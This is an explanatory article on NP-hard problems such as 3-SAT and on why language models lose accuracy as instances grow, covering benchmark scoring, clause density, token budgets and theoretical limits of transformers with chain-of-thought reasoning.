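# How language models lose accuracy on larger NP-hard problems, and what that shows about step-by-step reasoning

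## NP-hard problems and step-by-step reasoning in language models

NP-hard problems are computational problems for which nobody has found a method that is both fast and correct on every input. They arise in timetabling, delivery routing, circuit checking and puzzles such as Sudoku. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can solve small cases by writing out their reasoning step by step, but they fail more often on larger ones.

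In *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (2025), Yang, Wang and colleagues tested ten models on twelve NP-hard problems, each at ten levels of difficulty. Every model lost accuracy on every problem as the level rose. On 3-SAT, which asks for a true/false setting of variables that meets a list of conditions, DeepSeek-R1 declined most slowly but still ended at 15% or below. The other models the team queried online fell from 80% or more to almost zero. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and some newer ones hold up better. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) covers a related task, writing logical proofs. Accuracy still fell as the problems got larger for each of the twelve best models, though only gently for Gemini 3.1.

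Researchers disagree about why accuracy falls as problems get larger. The models may never carry out a procedure, and instead match surface patterns that happen to work on small cases, or they may carry one out but run out of room or make a mistake in a long calculation. Either would produce this decline. Distinguishing between them requires some vocabulary from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the number of steps they require.

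### P, NP, NP-complete and NP-hard

In complexity theory, a problem is a general question, and an instance is a specific case of it, such as a particular graph to colour. An algorithm counts as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's length. For an input of length n, an algorithm that takes at most n³ steps counts as fast, but one that needs 2ⁿ steps does not.

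The class P contains the yes/no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. One example is two-colouring, the problem of deciding whether every node of a graph can be red or blue with no edge joining two nodes of the same colour. An algorithm can start by colouring any node red. That node's neighbours must then be blue, their neighbours red, and so on, until every node in that piece of the graph is coloured or two neighbours clash. The algorithm repeats this for each separate piece.

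The class NP contains the yes/no problems whose "yes" answers have a witness, a proposed solution that is short and quick to check. One example is whether 8,633 has a divisor between 2 and 90. Finding a divisor takes some work, but anyone given the witness 89 can confirm it with a single division. Every problem in P is also in NP. *The P versus NP Problem* (Cook, 2022) sets out the open question of whether the two classes are the same, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize. Most complexity theorists believe they differ.

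A problem in NP is NP-complete if every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Three-colouring is NP-complete, although it adds only one colour to the easy problem above. Cook proved in 1971 that 3-SAT is NP-complete, and Richard Karp proved the same of 20 more problems a year later. Many hundreds are now known.

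NP-hard is the wider term, covering any problem at least as hard as every problem in NP, whether or not it belongs to NP itself. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem in its familiar form, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city once and returns to the start. It is easy to add up a route's length, but nobody knows a quick way to confirm that no shorter route exists.

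### Decision, search and optimisation

That example has three versions. In the decision version, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, the task is to determine whether any tour stays within a given budget. In the search version, the task is to find such a tour, and in the optimisation version, it is to find the shortest one. The decision version is NP-complete, and the optimisation version is NP-hard.

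In theory, finding a solution (search) is not much harder than determining whether one exists (decision). A program that only reports whether a logical formula has a solution can also be used to find one. Once the program reports that a solution exists, the first variable is set to true and the program is run again. If the answer is now "no", that variable is set to false instead. Repeating this for each variable gives a complete solution after one additional run per variable.

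The gap between deciding whether a solution exists and finding one is wider for language models, because random guessing gets half of a balanced set of yes/no questions right. Yang and colleagues therefore require a full solution and generate only instances that have one. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, posed 3-SAT both as a yes/no question and as a search for a solution. DeepSeek-R1 accurately recognised formulas that had a solution but often failed to find one. A "no" answer is also harder to check, because no known kind of short proof works for every unsolvable formula, so Hazra and colleagues labelled their formulas with MiniSAT, a conventional solver.

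### Exponential growth and the worst case

A formula with n true/false variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, and each extra variable doubles the count. Other problems grow faster still.

| Instance size n | Assignments to n variables | Ways to give n nodes three colours | Round trips through n cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 243 | 12 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 181,440 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 3.5 billion | about 6 × 10¹⁶ |
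| 100 | about 10³⁰ | about 5 × 10⁴⁷ | about 5 × 10¹⁵⁵ |

A computer that tested a billion assignments a second would need about 40 trillion years for the 100-variable case. Better algorithms skip most candidates. Cook cites a proven bound for 3-SAT of about 1.5ⁿ steps, and later work has lowered the base, but the growth is still exponential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* explain that a widely held conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, implies that no algorithm avoids exponential growth on the worst 3-SAT instances.

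Complexity theorists define an algorithm's running time at length n as the largest number of steps it takes on any input of that length. One family of hard inputs is therefore enough to make a problem hard, even if the rest are easy. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) describes practical performance far better than the worst case. Since about 2000, programs called SAT solvers have handled formulas from hardware and software checking with tens of thousands of variables and clauses. Fichte's *Modern SAT Solving* lists a car-repair diagnosis formula with 100 variables, which has about 10³⁰ possible assignments, and a deep-space mission-control formula with 10,000 variables.

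Solvers still can't finish some inputs in a reasonable time, so competitions rank solvers by how many inputs they finish. In the 2026 SAT Competition, the best single-processor entry solved 276 inputs within 5,000 seconds each, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), the news page of SAtRes, a group that builds solvers. The group's own 32-core entry solved 300 within 1,000 seconds each. An input's difficulty depends on its structure as well as its size. For example, random 3-SAT inputs are notoriously hard when they have close to 4.27 clauses per variable.

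### A formula solved by hand

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses. Each clause joins three literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. The task is to make each variable true or false so that every clause has at least one true literal. The first four clauses below are Cook's example with the letters changed, and the last three make it harder.

1. A or B or C
2. not A or B or not C
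3. A or not B or D
4. not A or not C or not D
5. not B or not C or D
6. not A or C or D
7. not B or C or not D

The classic method is backtracking search: try a choice, follow its consequences, and undo it when it leads to a contradiction. The consequences come from unit propagation. When a clause has no true literal yet and only one literal without a value, that literal must be true. Solvers of the 1990s combined the two in an algorithm known as DPLL, after its inventors Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, and modern solvers descend from it. A model working in plain text might write:

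> I try A = true. Clauses 1 and 3 hold. No other clause is down to one literal, so I need another choice. I try C = true. Clauses 6 and 7 hold. Clause 2 has only B left, so B = true. Clause 4 has only "not D" left, so D = false. Clause 5 now fails, because "not B", "not C" and D are all false. I go back to the choice of C and clear B and D too, since they followed from it. A = true stays. I try C = false. Clauses 2, 4 and 5 hold. Clause 6 has only D left, so D = true. Clause 7 has only "not B" left, so B = false. Every clause holds with A = true, B = false, C = false and D = true.

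Even here, the reasoner has to keep track of the current value of every variable, which values were free choices and which followed from them, and which alternatives it has already ruled out. It also has to recheck all the clauses after each new value. A computer program overwrites its memory as it goes, but a chain of text only gets longer. The line "B = true" remains in the text after the search has undone it, so the model has to work out which statement about B is current.

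Suppose the reasoner forgets to clear B and D. With C = false and the old value D = false, clause 6 fails. The reasoner goes back and tries A = false, but the old values then violate clause 3. Both branches seem closed, so it reports that the formula has no solution, although four of the 16 assignments satisfy it. This bookkeeping error produces a wrong answer even though the method is correct. Hazra and colleagues found the same kind of error in a DeepSeek-R1 transcript on a ten-variable formula, where the model backtracked and then kept treating a cleared variable as though it still had a value. Elsewhere it considered only 47 of the 48 clauses. It also tended to stop before exploring the whole tree, and a search can't show that no solution exists unless it closes every branch.

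### Chains of thought and token budgets

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its answer. Writing this text gives the model more rounds of computation than answering immediately would, and a place to keep partial results, but the length of the chain still limits what it can compute.

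Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. This training usually uses reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that reach a desired result, here mostly correct answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. Yang and colleagues found that on 3-SAT, DeepSeek-R1 used 10,000 to 20,000 tokens on the instances it solved, while versions of GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, used fewer than 2,000.

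A token budget is the most text a model may write on one instance. The worked example took a couple of hundred tokens for two branches, so at that rate a search with a thousand branches would take about 100,000 tokens. Budgets in published tests are often far smaller, and a model that hits the limit scores zero, just as it would for a logical error. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the open model QwQ-32B had a budget of 7,500 tokens, and its most common error on 3-SAT was a missing or malformed answer, mainly because it had not finished reasoning.

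Experimenters can also vary the token budget. In *LLM Complexity*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models write up to 16,000 tokens per instance, cut the text at a series of shorter lengths, and prompted for an answer from each fragment, which let them plot accuracy against tokens for each task. Problems in harder complexity classes did not always need more tokens. For lists of 80 numbers, Nvidia's Nemotron-253B needed more tokens to reach 50% accuracy on sorting, which an ordinary program does in roughly n log n steps, than on subset sum, an NP-hard problem that asks whether some of the numbers add up to a target. Wu and colleagues suggest that sorting requires a long output in which errors spread, whereas a few local trials often settle a subset-sum instance. If they are right, NP-hardness is a poor guide to how much text a model will need on a typical instance.

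### Knowing, executing and coding a procedure

Algorithmic reasoning means carrying out a procedure that would give the right answer at any size, given enough steps and no mistakes. A model may be reasoning this way even if it gets a large instance wrong, just as someone who has mastered long division can still get a forty-digit quotient wrong. A right answer on a small instance could also be luck, since a blind guess at the seven-clause formula above succeeds one time in four.

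A single accuracy score can fail to distinguish three abilities. Knowing a procedure, such as backtracking search, means being able to state it. Executing it by hand means working through every step in the chain of thought and keeping track of the intermediate values. Writing code for it requires choosing a suitable algorithm and programming it correctly, but a processor then carries out the steps. A model may be able to state a procedure but fail to execute it by hand. Wu and colleagues barred their models from using tools or running programs, so their curves measure execution by hand. Yang and colleagues also gave their models no tools, and they found that DeepSeek-R1's failed attempts contained error-prone manual calculation, skipped steps and, eventually, guesses.

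Models that write code don't have to carry out each step themselves, but they can still fail. Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, asked twelve models to write Python programs for pairs of problems that differ in one structural detail, with the problems reworded to remove textbook cues. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the twelve, solved every version of the two-colouring problem and 52.4% of the three-colouring versions. Mistakes in working through the steps by hand cannot explain that gap, because the computer carried out the steps. The failures came from the algorithm the model chose, the code it wrote, or the time the program took to run.

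## How instance size and difficulty are measured

A claim that a model fails "above 20" is unclear unless it states what was counted. Experimenters usually raise the number of variables in a formula, nodes in a graph or items in a list, because a generator program can set those numbers directly. This also increases the length of the prompt, the length of the answer, the number of candidate solutions, and the work a conventional solver has to do. These quantities grow at different rates, and any of them could explain a fall in accuracy.

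### Quantities that grow with an instance

Prompt length depends partly on how the experimenter writes the instance. A travelling salesman instance with 20 cities takes 40 numbers if the prompt gives map coordinates and 190 if it lists the distance between every pair. With 40 cities, it takes 80 numbers as coordinates and 780 as distances. *Reasoning in a Combinatorial and Constrained World* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned 43 optimisation problems into everyday scenarios, with prompts ranging from 190 to 10,022 words. A model could fail on the longest of these by misreading the data before it starts searching for a solution.

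How much the required answer lengthens with instance size depends on the task. A yes/no verdict on a formula is one word at any size, an assignment has one value per variable, and a sorted list repeats every item. Wu and colleagues explain partly by this difference why sorting needed more tokens than subset sum.

The number of candidate solutions can badly overstate difficulty. A graph with 20 nodes has about a million possible two-colourings, but a fast method can determine whether any of them is valid by visiting each node only once.

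Solver effort measures more directly how much search an instance requires. In *Experimental results on the crossover point in random 3-SAT*, Crawford and Auton (1996) counted branch points, where their backtracking solver had to try setting a variable to both true and false. Each row below is an average over 1,000 random formulas.

| Variables | Clauses | Clauses per variable | Possible assignments | Mean branch points |
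|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 218 | 4.4 | about 10¹⁵ | 6 |
| 200 | 854 | 4.3 | about 10⁶⁰ | 1,268 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 10 | about 10⁶⁰ | 8 |
| 300 | 1,278 | 4.3 | about 10⁹⁰ | 44,646 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | about 10³⁰¹ | 26,376 |

The two kinds of 200-variable formula have the same number of possible assignments, but the kind with more than twice as many clauses, and so a much longer prompt, needed only about 1/150 as much branching. The first row matters most for language models, since many tests use formulas of 50 variables or fewer. At that size a good solver searches very little and mostly follows consequences through the clauses. The count omits the work of choosing each branching variable, which the solver did by first working out the effects of several candidates. A model reasoning in text would have to write that work down or choose less well.

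Solver effort also doesn't always predict model accuracy. In *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, Verma (2026) built unsatisfiable formulas from two kinds of graph, keeping the number of variables and clauses nearly equal. At about 60 variables, a modern solver ran into a median of 5,550 dead ends on one kind and 117 on the other. Of three language models tested on smaller versions with 12 to 30 variables, two did better on the kind that was easy for the solver and one did much worse. The solver gap is narrower at those sizes, but the result is still a reason not to treat solver time as a universal measure of difficulty.

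Benchmarks that span many problems often replace the count with a numbered level, as Yang and colleagues did. The levels rank instances of one problem by difficulty, but level 6 isn't necessarily twice as hard as level 3, or as hard as level 6 of another problem.

### Clause density and the phase transition

Clause density is the number of clauses in a formula divided by the number of variables. To make a random 3-SAT formula, a generator picks three different variables at random for each clause and negates each variable with probability one half. At low density, few clauses constrain each variable, so nearly every formula has a solution. As density rises, the clauses conflict more often, until almost no formula has a solution. For large formulas this change is abrupt and happens near 4.27 clauses per variable, where about half the formulas have a solution. Researchers call it a phase transition.

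Backtracking solvers are slowest near the same point. Below it, a solver usually finds one of many solutions quickly. Well above it, each choice soon leads to a contradiction, so the solver can abandon whole branches early. Near the transition, formulas have few solutions but many partial assignments that look promising for a long time. Crawford and Auton also searched for hard formulas at low density, generating a million with 200 variables at each density they tried between 1.8 and 3. The hardest of these was many times easier for their solver than the easiest unsatisfiable formula near the transition.

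The figure of 4.27 clauses per variable describes large formulas. Crawford and Auton found that half of the formulas with 3 variables are satisfiable at about 19 clauses, or 6.3 per variable. This ratio falls to 4.55 at 20 variables and 4.27 at 200. In *Revisiting the cavity-method threshold for random 3-SAT*, Lundow and Markström (2017) found that it fell from 4.290 at 100 variables to 4.262 at 375. They argue that its limit is at most 4.262 if the ratio keeps falling, whereas a non-rigorous calculation from statistical physics gives 4.267. As of 2017, nobody had proved that the ratio for 3-SAT approaches a fixed limit.

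That dispute over the third decimal place doesn't affect tests of language models, but the shift at small sizes does. At density 4.27, more than 60% of 20-variable formulas are satisfiable, compared with half of 200-variable ones. A study that raises the number of variables while holding density at 4.27 therefore also lowers the share of formulas for which "satisfiable" is the right answer. Hazra and colleagues marked the hard region around 4.267, but their formulas had at most ten variables, and formulas that small split evenly between satisfiable and unsatisfiable at a noticeably higher density.

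The location of the hard region also depends on the solver. In *Random 3-SAT*, Coarfa, Demopoulos and colleagues (2003) fixed the density, raised the number of variables and measured how the median running time grew. For a backtracking solver, growth changed from polynomial to exponential at a density of about 3.8. The change came near 3 for a solver based on integer programming, and somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5 for one that builds a compact representation of every solution. The third solver had no peak near 4.26. Coarfa and colleagues also point out that complexity is about how running time grows with size, so an experiment that varies only density at one fixed size provides little evidence about it. A dip in a model's accuracy near 4.27 would suggest that the model has trouble where backtracking solvers do, but it would not show how the model's accuracy changes as formulas get larger.

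### Satisfiability ratio and guessing

The satisfiability ratio of a formula is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ, the total number of assignments to its n variables. It equals the chance that a random assignment satisfies the formula. For the seven-clause formula solved by hand above, the ratio is 25%.

For random formulas, the average ratio follows from the number of clauses. A guess violates a clause only if it makes all three literals false, which happens in one of eight cases. The guess therefore satisfies any one clause with probability 7/8, and all m independently drawn clauses with probability (7/8)ᵐ. Multiplying by 2ⁿ gives the expected number of satisfying assignments, a formula that *BeyondBench* (2025), a reasoning benchmark with generated 3-SAT instances, uses in setting difficulty. At density 4.27 the numbers are:

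| Variables n | Clauses m | Assignments 2ⁿ | Chance that a guess satisfies all clauses | Expected satisfying assignments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 | 32 | 6% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 43 | 1,024 | 0.3% | 3.3 |
| 25 | 107 | about 34 million | about 6 in 10 million | 21 |
| 50 | 213 | about 10¹⁵ | about 4 in 10 trillion | 500 |

A single guess can raise the score by up to six percentage points at five variables, but by nothing measurable at 25. Trial and error adds much more. Suppose a model tries 20 random assignments and checks each one correctly. It succeeds about 72% of the time on a five-variable formula with two solutions, and about 6% of the time on a ten-variable formula with three. Its accuracy drops steeply as the formulas grow, even though it makes no mistakes and only ever guesses at random.

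In the last column, the expected number of solutions rises to 500 even though roughly half the formulas at that density have none, because a minority with huge numbers of solutions pulls up the average. Two formulas with the same numbers of variables and clauses can therefore differ greatly in how easy they are to solve by guessing. To account for this, Hazra and colleagues used a separate program to count every formula's solutions. Most of the models they tested did better on formulas with a higher ratio of solutions to possible assignments, while DeepSeek-R1's accuracy hardly depended on this ratio.

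### Verdicts and witnesses

When a test asks only for a yes/no verdict, a model can score well by giving the same answer every time. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) gave twelve models random formulas with 75 variables at five densities. Most models called almost every formula satisfiable. Their accuracy fell from close to 100% at density 3.5, where nearly all formulas are satisfiable, to close to zero at densities of 5 and above, where very few are. This drop looks like a collapse in reasoning even though the models' answers barely changed.

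When a test has equal numbers of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas at each size, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Zhang and colleagues went further and matched each unsatisfiable formula with a nearly identical satisfiable one, giving credit only when a model judged both correctly. Another safeguard is to choose densities where the answer is uncertain. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro, 2025) did this for logic problems written in English, using only settings where between 35% and 65% of random instances were satisfiable.

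Even then, surface features can partly predict the answer. In *Predicting Satisfiability at the Phase Transition*, Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown predicted satisfiability with about 70% accuracy across a wide range of formula sizes, using features that are quick to compute. A model that levels off at 65% or 70% on large formulas may therefore have picked up statistical cues without solving any of the formulas.

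Requiring a witness removes most of this problem, because the score from guessing then falls towards zero as formulas grow. The same model's accuracy can level off at 50% on verdicts while falling to zero on witnesses. An analyst can compare the two by converting each score to (score − g)/(1 − g), where g is the score from guessing. With g at 50%, a verdict score of 75% becomes 50%.

Unsatisfiable formulas have no solution for a model to find. Yang and colleagues left them out, while Hazra and colleagues included them in their search task and accepted "no" as the right answer. Hazra and colleagues point out that a model could therefore score well at high clause density by assuming that a long list of clauses has no solution.

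Leaving out unsatisfiable formulas also has a drawback, because finding a solution can be much easier than showing that none exists. *On the Empirical Time Complexity of Random 3-SAT at the Phase Transition* covers solvers that start from a trial assignment and keep adjusting it, which can find solutions but cannot prove that a formula has none. At the phase transition, the median running time of the three solvers tested grew only polynomially with size. In contrast, the number of branch points in Crawford and Auton's solver, which handles both satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, doubled with about every 20 extra variables. A test that uses only satisfiable random formulas may therefore require far less search than one would expect of an NP-complete problem.

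### Feasible, optimal and nearly optimal answers

Optimisation problems allow finer scoring. An answer is feasible if it obeys every constraint, and optimal if no feasible answer is better. The gap to the optimum is how much worse a feasible answer is than the best one, as a percentage of the best value. Jiang and colleagues scored the same answers on all three measures at three instance sizes. The table gives their results for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, with the gap converted from the logarithmic average they report.

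| Instance size | Feasible | Optimal | Average gap among feasible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 98.9% | 90.9% | about 0.6% |
| Medium | 98.0% | 72.8% | about 5% |
| Large | 95.5% | 57.2% | about 19% |

In the table, the share of feasible answers hardly changes with instance size, while the share of optimal answers falls steeply. For many problems, feasibility mostly tests whether a model can keep track of the constraints. In the traveling salesman problem, any round trip through all the cities is feasible, so a careful model can always produce one without searching. Optimality is far stricter, since a tour 1% too long scores the same as one twice the best length. In 3-SAT the two measures are the same, because satisfying the constraints is the whole task.

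The gap gives credit for near misses and usually produces a smoother curve, but infeasible answers have no gap and are left out of the average. On the large instances, xAI's Grok-4.1-Fast had an average gap of about 15%, smaller than GPT-5.1's. But fewer of its answers were feasible (83.7%) and fewer were optimal (53.4%). If the infeasible answers came mainly from the hardest instances, leaving them out favors the model that failed on more of those instances.

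### Summarising a curve

The simplest summary of an accuracy curve is the failure point, the instance size at which accuracy falls below a stated level, such as 50%. That level suits tests that require a witness. On balanced yes/no questions, random guessing averages 50%, so 75%, halfway between guessing and perfect accuracy, is a better choice. The failure point doesn't show the shape of the curve. A model that declines slowly from the start can have the same failure point as one that is perfect up to 19 variables and no better than guessing from 21.

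A fitted curve uses all the sizes. It is often an exponential decay, with accuracy e^(−n/s) at size n. The decay scale s is the size at which accuracy has fallen to 37%. If s is 20 variables, the formula predicts 78% at five variables, 50% at about 14 and 8% at 50. The fit is only useful if the real curve has roughly that shape, and a good match over a narrow range is weak evidence about larger sizes. In Lundow and Markström's example from 2-SAT, the version with two literals per clause, a simple curve fits the data well between 100 and 250 variables and points to an eventual threshold of 1.15, but the proven value is 1.

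Both summaries are more precise when there are more instances per size. When a model solves half of 50 instances, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 37% to 63%. With the 70 instances per size that Zhang and colleagues used in their later experiments, it runs from 39% to 61%. Hazra and colleagues generated 300 formulas for each combination of size and density, which would give 44% to 56% if a model attempted all of them. Narrowing the interval to five points on either side takes nearly 400 instances. Errors in accuracy also shift the estimated failure point. If accuracy drops by two points per extra variable, an error of 13 points moves the estimate by six or seven variables. A model that solves none of 50 instances could have a true accuracy of up to 7%.

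Instances of equal size also vary in difficulty. Among Crawford and Auton's 1,000 formulas with 200 variables and 854 clauses, the hardest required more than three times the average number of branch points. Running a model many times on a few instances measures its consistency on those instances, but gives little evidence of how it would perform on others.

### Timeouts and truncated answers

Models leave more answers unfinished on larger instances, so the way a study scores unfinished answers can change how steeply accuracy appears to fall. Excluding them usually makes the decline look gentler, because the instances a model finishes tend to be easier. Counting them as wrong makes the decline look steeper and mixes cases where the model ran out of output space with errors in reasoning.

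GPT-5's results in Zhang and colleagues' paired test show how much a score can depend on the way unfinished runs are counted. The model judged both formulas correctly in 79% of pairs at 25 variables. At 50 variables the figure was 35%, but only about 20% of the runs finished, and Zhang and colleagues left the point off their graph. If the 35% covers finished pairs only, counting the rest as wrong would reduce it to 7% or less.

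Refusals and unreadable answers cause the same problem. Verma counted them as wrong, which gave Mistral Large 3 a score of 38% on satisfiable random formulas. The model gave no usable verdict on 58% of the formulas, and its accuracy on the rest was about 90%.

Truncated answers can be hard to identify. Verma ran Nvidia's reasoning model Nemotron 3 Ultra with a budget of 16,384 tokens. The provider's software flagged none of 171 answers as truncated, but 45 had used at least 95% of the budget. On one family of unsatisfiable formulas, all 28 answers with a readable verdict had hit the limit, and the model's accuracy was under 4%. That family was the easiest of the unsatisfiable ones for a conventional solver. Without the token counts, a reader could easily mistake the low accuracy for a failure of logic.

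Unequal token limits also complicate comparisons between models. Hazra and colleagues allowed DeepSeek-R1 up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning, GPT-4o 16,000 tokens in total and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 8,192. The limits probably did not decide the ranking, since every model except R1 kept its answers at a roughly constant length as the formulas got longer.

Solver researchers face the same problem and often report medians, as Coarfa and colleagues did, because the median running time can be calculated once more than half the runs have finished. For language models, Jiang and colleagues plotted the share of instances solved within each token budget, up to about 100,000 tokens. If the curve is still rising at the limit, some failures probably occurred because the model ran out of tokens. In their tests, the share of feasible answers rose quickly and then levelled off, while the share of optimal answers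 rose more slowly and levelled off at a much lower level.

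## What theory says about the number of steps needed

A larger token budget helps only if some chain of that length can solve the problem. Complexity theorists have worked out what a language model with ideal weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour) could compute with a chain of a given length. They have also proved that some problems need long chains whatever the weights are.

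### A transformer that answers at once

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed sequence of layers. At each position, a layer first combines information from earlier positions, an operation called attention, and then does a small calculation on the result. Each layer processes all positions at the same time, so a longer prompt increases the work in each layer but not the number of layers that run in sequence.

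Theorists describe this limit with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The number of gates may grow as a power of the input length, and each gate may have any number of inputs. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines the standard proof that a transformer that answers without intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proof replaces each part of each transformer layer with a small circuit and joins the circuits. MAJORITY gates are necessary because attention averages over many positions.

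Many useful calculations fit within TC⁰, including multiplying long numbers and finding a median, but long sequences of dependent steps probably don't. Suppose a prompt gives the order of five cups and then a long list of swaps, and asks for the final order. This is a version of a problem that is widely conjectured to lie outside TC⁰, according to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). An even simpler example uses a graph made of two separate chains of nodes, and the task is to name the last node of the chain that contains a given node. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that no transformer can do this without intermediate steps for graphs of every size, under the similar conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class that contains the cup problem. As of August 2026, according to Kolaitis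 and Sengupta, nobody had even ruled out that TC⁰ equals P.

### How written tokens add steps

When a model writes a token, it adds the token to its input and runs all its layers again. A chain of T tokens therefore gives it T passes in sequence, and each pass can use the tokens from earlier passes. On the cup problem, the model can write the new order after every swap, so each token requires only one easy update.

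Li and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on four tasks, including a version of the cup problem and working out the output of a circuit. On the three tasks that seem to require sequential work, a few layers were enough for models with a chain of thought, while models without one needed a great many layers or failed altogether.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the length of its chain of thought. In the table, n is the length of the input.

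| Tokens written | What some transformer can solve | What no transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | Many problems in TC⁰ | The cup problem, if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more | Whether one node of a directed graph can reach another, under a similar conjecture |
| About n | The cup problem, and anything a simple computer can do in about n steps | Anything that takes a simple computer much more than n² steps |
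| Any fixed power of n | Every problem in P | Any problem outside P |

The second row covers very short chains, since log n is only about 20 for a prompt of a million tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that chains of this length add little, and Kolaitis and Sengupta report a tighter result, that the model stays within TC⁰. In the last row, transformers with polynomial-length chains solve exactly the yes/no problems in P.

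### The simulation argument

The "simple computer" in the table is a Turing machine, a mathematical model of computation that theorists use to define running time. It has a tape divided into cells and a head that sits over one cell. At each step, the machine reads the symbol under the head, then follows a fixed set of rules to write a symbol in its place, move the head, and enter a new internal state. Turing machines can run any ordinary program with at most a polynomial slowdown.

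Merrill and Sabharwal designed a transformer that imitates a Turing machine by writing one token per machine step. It never writes out the whole tape. Each token records only what changed: the new internal state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. To produce the next token, the transformer does the following:

1. It adds up all the recorded moves, which gives the current position of the head.
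2. It uses attention to find the most recent earlier token written when the head was at that position.
3. It reads the symbol recorded there and applies the machine's rules to get the next change.

The second operation deals with the main difficulty of backtracking in text, which is that a line such as "B = true" stays in the chain after the search has undone it. The transformer always retrieves the latest record and ignores the older ones. With suitable weights, a transformer can therefore carry out backtracking search without bookkeeping errors for as long as it has room to write. This rules out the claim that the architecture of language models prevents them from carrying out algorithms, which is the strongest version of the claim that they don't carry them out.

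The construction assumes that attention falls entirely on the best-matching positions, whereas real models spread it over many. It also assumes that the network rescales its internal numbers in a slightly unusual way. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary attention can also simulate any Turing machine, if the chain has no length limit.

Merrill and Sabharwal also proved an upper limit on how much a chain can compute, by simulating the transformer with an ordinary program. To compute each new token, the program compares it with every earlier one. If the prompt has n tokens and the chain has t, this takes about (n + t)² quick comparisons. So when t is at least n, a chain of t tokens can do no more than roughly t² steps of ordinary computing.

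Li and colleagues proved a similar result for circuits. A transformer can evaluate a circuit with T gates in about T tokens by writing the output of one gate at a time. For example, a circuit with fewer than 700 two-input gates can check whether an assignment satisfies a particular 3-SAT formula with 50 variables and 213 clauses, so a transformer can check one assignment in at most about 700 tokens. Checking all 2⁵⁰ assignments this way would take nearly 10¹⁸ tokens.

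Models that reason without writing text have a different limit. Some experimental models do this by feeding their internal numbers back into the network, an approach called latent thought. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, showed that the number of rounds such a model needs depends on the depth of a circuit (its longest path), whereas the number of steps in a written chain depends on the total number of gates. For comparison, a knockout tournament with 1,024 players has 1,023 matches but only ten rounds. If each match stands for a gate, a written chain computes the matches one by one, while a latent-thought model can compute a whole round at once if its internal lists of numbers are long enough.

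### Minimum chain lengths

The simulation gives chains that are long enough, but shorter ones might also work. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves minimum lengths for several problems with fast algorithms. The simplest is parity, which means deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. The chain for parity must grow at least in proportion to the length of the string. The same holds for multiplication, finding a median, and deciding whether one node of a graph can reach another.

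The proof covers transformers with hard attention, in which each attention unit attends to exactly one position. It first fixes some of the input bits at values that attract the attention units, so that every number inside the network depends on only a few of the remaining bits. If the chain is much shorter than the input, fixing a few more bits determines every token in it, and therefore the answer. But many bits are still free, and flipping any one of them changes the parity, so the model must give a wrong answer for some setting of those bits.

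Amiri and colleagues also trained transformers on parity for strings of up to 500 bits. The full chain recorded the running parity after every bit. The models still succeeded when the chain included only every second or third step, but not when the gaps were longer. Meaningless dots in place of the steps helped much less, even when there were far more dots than bits. The models therefore needed tokens that recorded intermediate results, not just extra passes.

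*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) reaches similar conclusions using a model of transformers that limits how much information can flow into each new token. It proves that chains must grow at least in proportion to input length for three problems, including graph reachability and deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s. In experiments on these problems, GPT-5.2's use of reasoning tokens grew roughly linearly with input length, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more tokens. Accuracy fell substantially when the token budget was too small. Long chains on large instances are therefore not necessarily inefficient.

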